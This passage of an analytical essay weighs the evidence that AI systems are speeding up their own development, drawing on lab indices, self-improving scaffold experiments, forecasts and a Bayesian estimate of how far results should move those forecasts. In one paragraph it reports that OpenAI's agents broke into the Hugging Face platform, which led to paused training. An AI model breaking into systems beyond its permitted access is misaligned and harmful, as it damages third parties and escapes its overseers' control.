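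The rise from threefold to 52-fold between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview doesn't show what made the models better. In a DGM run, the late improver differs from the early one only through changes the loop itself made. Between these two models, Anthropic's staff worked for almost a year, with AI tools but also with other inputs. The same rise could have appeared whether Claude contributed half of the progress or none of it.

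In another Anthropic experiment, agents running on Claude carried out a whole research project on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs.

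If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours, so the comparison is little evidence of who makes better use of an hour. But at $22.50 an hour, the agents were cheap for research. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, however, and large-scale results are the ones that matter in model development. Some of the evolved scaffolds had a similar problem, since their large gains on one benchmark shrank on another.

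### Choosing what to try next

In the DGM, a separate model decided what each agent should change, which may have been the hardest part of self-modification. Laboratories face the same division between choosing what to do and doing it, on a larger scale. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue.

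To measure this judgment, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real working sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the difference between them has a z of about 2.1, so the improvement is probably real.

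The absolute win rate is hard to interpret because the test included only moments at which a human had chosen poorly. To check whether the judging model was biased, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the model wins 64% of the time on poor decisions and 20% on strong ones, it would beat the researcher overall only if more than two-thirds of all decisions were poor. Asking Claude could therefore help a researcher a great deal if they knew which decisions were going wrong, but handing over every decision would probably make a laboratory's choices worse.

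### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

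These are Anthropic's ratings of its own work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company compiled them from internal records, including Slack messages. Even if the ratings were perfect, the index would measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done.

Suppose the 26% is a share of the human time the work would once have taken, and Claude now does that part instantly. The remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole would go 1.35 times as fast. The AL3 work could add much more, or very little, depending on how long people spend directing it. The share can also rise without speeding up anything people were already doing. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that an engineer estimated would have taken a human four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the laboratory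 than four years of human work.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months looks explosive partly because AL4 is a threshold. Even if Claude's ability rose steadily, many tasks of similar difficulty could cross from AL3 to AL4 within a few months, which would make the index rise sharply.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. They are unlikely to match 30,000 independent researchers, because agents that share a model tend to share its blind spots. In the repeated-revision test by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the 55 tasks included at least one that all 30 agents failed in every round and 23 that a majority failed. Those agents were not very varied, so a pool drawn from several companies might do better.

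In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As of mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.

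That ratio measures the agents' running time, not their results. If an hour of an agent's time were worth a tenth of a researcher's, the agents would add 31% to the organisation's labour. If it were worth as much as a researcher's, total labour would have quadrupled. OpenAI's other figures suggest that an agent's hour is worth much less than a researcher's. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. The company expects overall progress to be slower than these activity figures suggest.

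OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Moving from intern to researcher thus mainly requires better judgment, the area where the measured evidence is weakest.

Google DeepMind has made the strongest claim about results but given the fewest numbers. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports an interview with the laboratory's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, that the Financial Times published on 29 November 2026. He said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' capabilities. Ten days earlier, on the company's podcast, he had said that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models and run experiments with it. He also said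 that the laboratory was still far from a complete cycle without human intervention. These statements are consistent only if he uses "recursive self-improvement" in its broad sense.

According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), Google did not disclose how much computing power the agents control or how much of the gain comes from automated research. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that Kavukcuoglu also attributed much of the leap to investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no big sudden change.

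He also cited a faster pace of releases, and his colleague Logan Kilpatrick had made the same point in September about Gemini versions that appeared weeks apart. This is weak evidence because a company can release several variants of a single advance. Google's four new models, for example, serve different purposes, such as faster responses or more advanced research.

### Other inputs that hold the loop back

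Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, after its engineers began merging much more code. They merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to matter more as other limits are removed.

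Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research judgment, a conservative reading "still implies compounding acceleration". In this scenario, people mostly set directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude does the rest. By Amdahl's law, however, a fixed human share limits the gain. If 5% of the original work still needs a person and takes as long as before, research can go at most 20 times as fast, and at 9% the limit is about 11 times. That would be an enormous speed-up, but research would then stay at the new speed. For the acceleration to continue, either the human share has to keep shrinking, which requires the better judgment that the scenario assumes Claude never gets, or people have to set directions faster.

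A laboratory can also restrict its own work. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it further restricted work on its Astra model because of possible cyber risks. In the following week, Astra's share of the computing power that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved the hardware to other work, and the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model can therefore slow work on that model sharply but have much less effect on the laboratory's research as a whole.

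### What the forecasters use

Several people have predicted when recursive self-improvement will arrive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", though with people still involved. He said full automation might come by the end of the year, and no later than 2027.

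The forecasters discussed here who explain their reasoning don't use archive curves such as the DGM's rise from 20% to 50%. Anthropic's essay, which Clark co-wrote, relies on public benchmarks, the company's internal data and the length of tasks that models can complete. Davidson and Houlden started from economic estimates of the returns to research, and Cunningham and colleagues started from an index of model capabilities and surveys of engineers.

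Their evidence has a similar weakness, however. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. Anthropic writes that this length now doubles roughly every four months, compared with seven months earlier, and takes this as a sign that progress is accelerating. It gives three examples a year apart:

| Model | Task length | Doublings since the model above |
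| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 3, March 2024 | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.5 hours | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

By these figures, progress was faster in the first year than in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, and the longer record shows a faster trend than before. But even if progress were accelerating, the trend alone would not be enough to determine the cause. Computing power and research staff grew quickly over the same period, and they could accelerate progress even if AI had contributed nothing to its own development.

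Outside observers disagree on the same point. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, expects research to speed up as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people do. That holds as long as slower steps, such as training runs, don't limit the pace. Thickstun says that past attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems produced minor gains and no big creative leaps. Aguirre believes that companies are now much closer to such leaps.

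Papers on archive-based systems report their results more carefully than they use the word "compound". *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) says that the DGM's design enables "compounding gains in coding" and that self-improvements "can compound across different experimental settings", but it also says that it has not established self-accelerating improvement. Its evidence for the second phrase is the maths-grading comparison, in which the head start made no statistically significant difference to the final scores. For future work, it proposes tasks that adapt to the agents and agents that can edit the rules for selection and testing. These changes would remove real limits on the search but leave the model frozen.

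*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. It covers loops that retrain models as well as those that rewrite scaffolds. It concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". Among the main constraints it lists are the quality of feedback, updates that interfere with each other, and a lack of independent validation. All three are less of a problem on coding benchmarks than in most other settings.

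### How far a curve should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on the value of a rising curve. What matters is how much more likely the curve is under one explanation than under another. If a rising curve over 80 steps has a probability of 0.95 when improvements compound and 0.90 when the improver never changes, then seeing one multiplies the odds of compounding by

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

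The 0.90 is a guess, but a high value is reasonable because any running best tends to rise. The DGM's control run climbed from 20% to 39% even with a fixed improver.

Suppose a forecaster considers three explanations, giving 50% to a fixed improver, 30% to an improver that got better once, early in the run, and 20% to compounding. The table compares the curve with two possible results of swap tests, using invented but plausible probabilities.

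| Result | If the improver is fixed | If it improved once | If it compounds | Probability of compounding afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising curve over 80 steps | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20.5% |
| One swap, late improver wins | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 37.6% |
| Repeated swaps, growing advantage | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 68.6% |

The curve raises her probability of compounding from 20% to 20.5%. A single swap that favours the late improver nearly rules out a fixed improver, but it leaves the odds between one early gain and compounding unchanged at three to two. The hyperagents' result on maths grading is of this kind, and a forecaster might reasonably give it less weight than the table does because their starting agent failed on format. Only an advantage that grows over repeated swaps makes compounding the most likely explanation. That result multiplies the odds of compounding against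 a fixed improver by 12, as much as about 46 independent rising curves would. Published curves are far from independent, since many start from the same crude agent and would rise for the same reason.

So far this concerns only scaffolds. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% probability that an AI system will train its own successor by the end of 2028 if scaffold loops compound, and 40% if they don't. Her forecast starts at 42.0%. The rising curve raises it to 42.1%, and the growing advantage in repeated swaps raises it to 46.9%. Someone who sees a much closer connection between scaffold loops and model training, and puts the probabilities at 80% and 30%, would go from 40.0% to 40.3% with the curve and to 64.3% with the swaps. The curve changes both forecasts by a fraction of a percentage point. The two forecasters disagree about how much a perfect scaffold experiment would change their forecasts,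 entirely because they disagree about the step from scaffolds to model training.

A laboratory could test that step more directly by extending Anthropic's speed test. It would give successive models the same training recipe and computing budget, let each model improve the recipe, and then train a large model with each revised recipe. A growing advantage for later models would show that they were getting better at developing models. To measure how much of that growth came from AI, the laboratory would also need some teams that develop models with less AI help. No company has reported running such a comparison at the scale of its main models.
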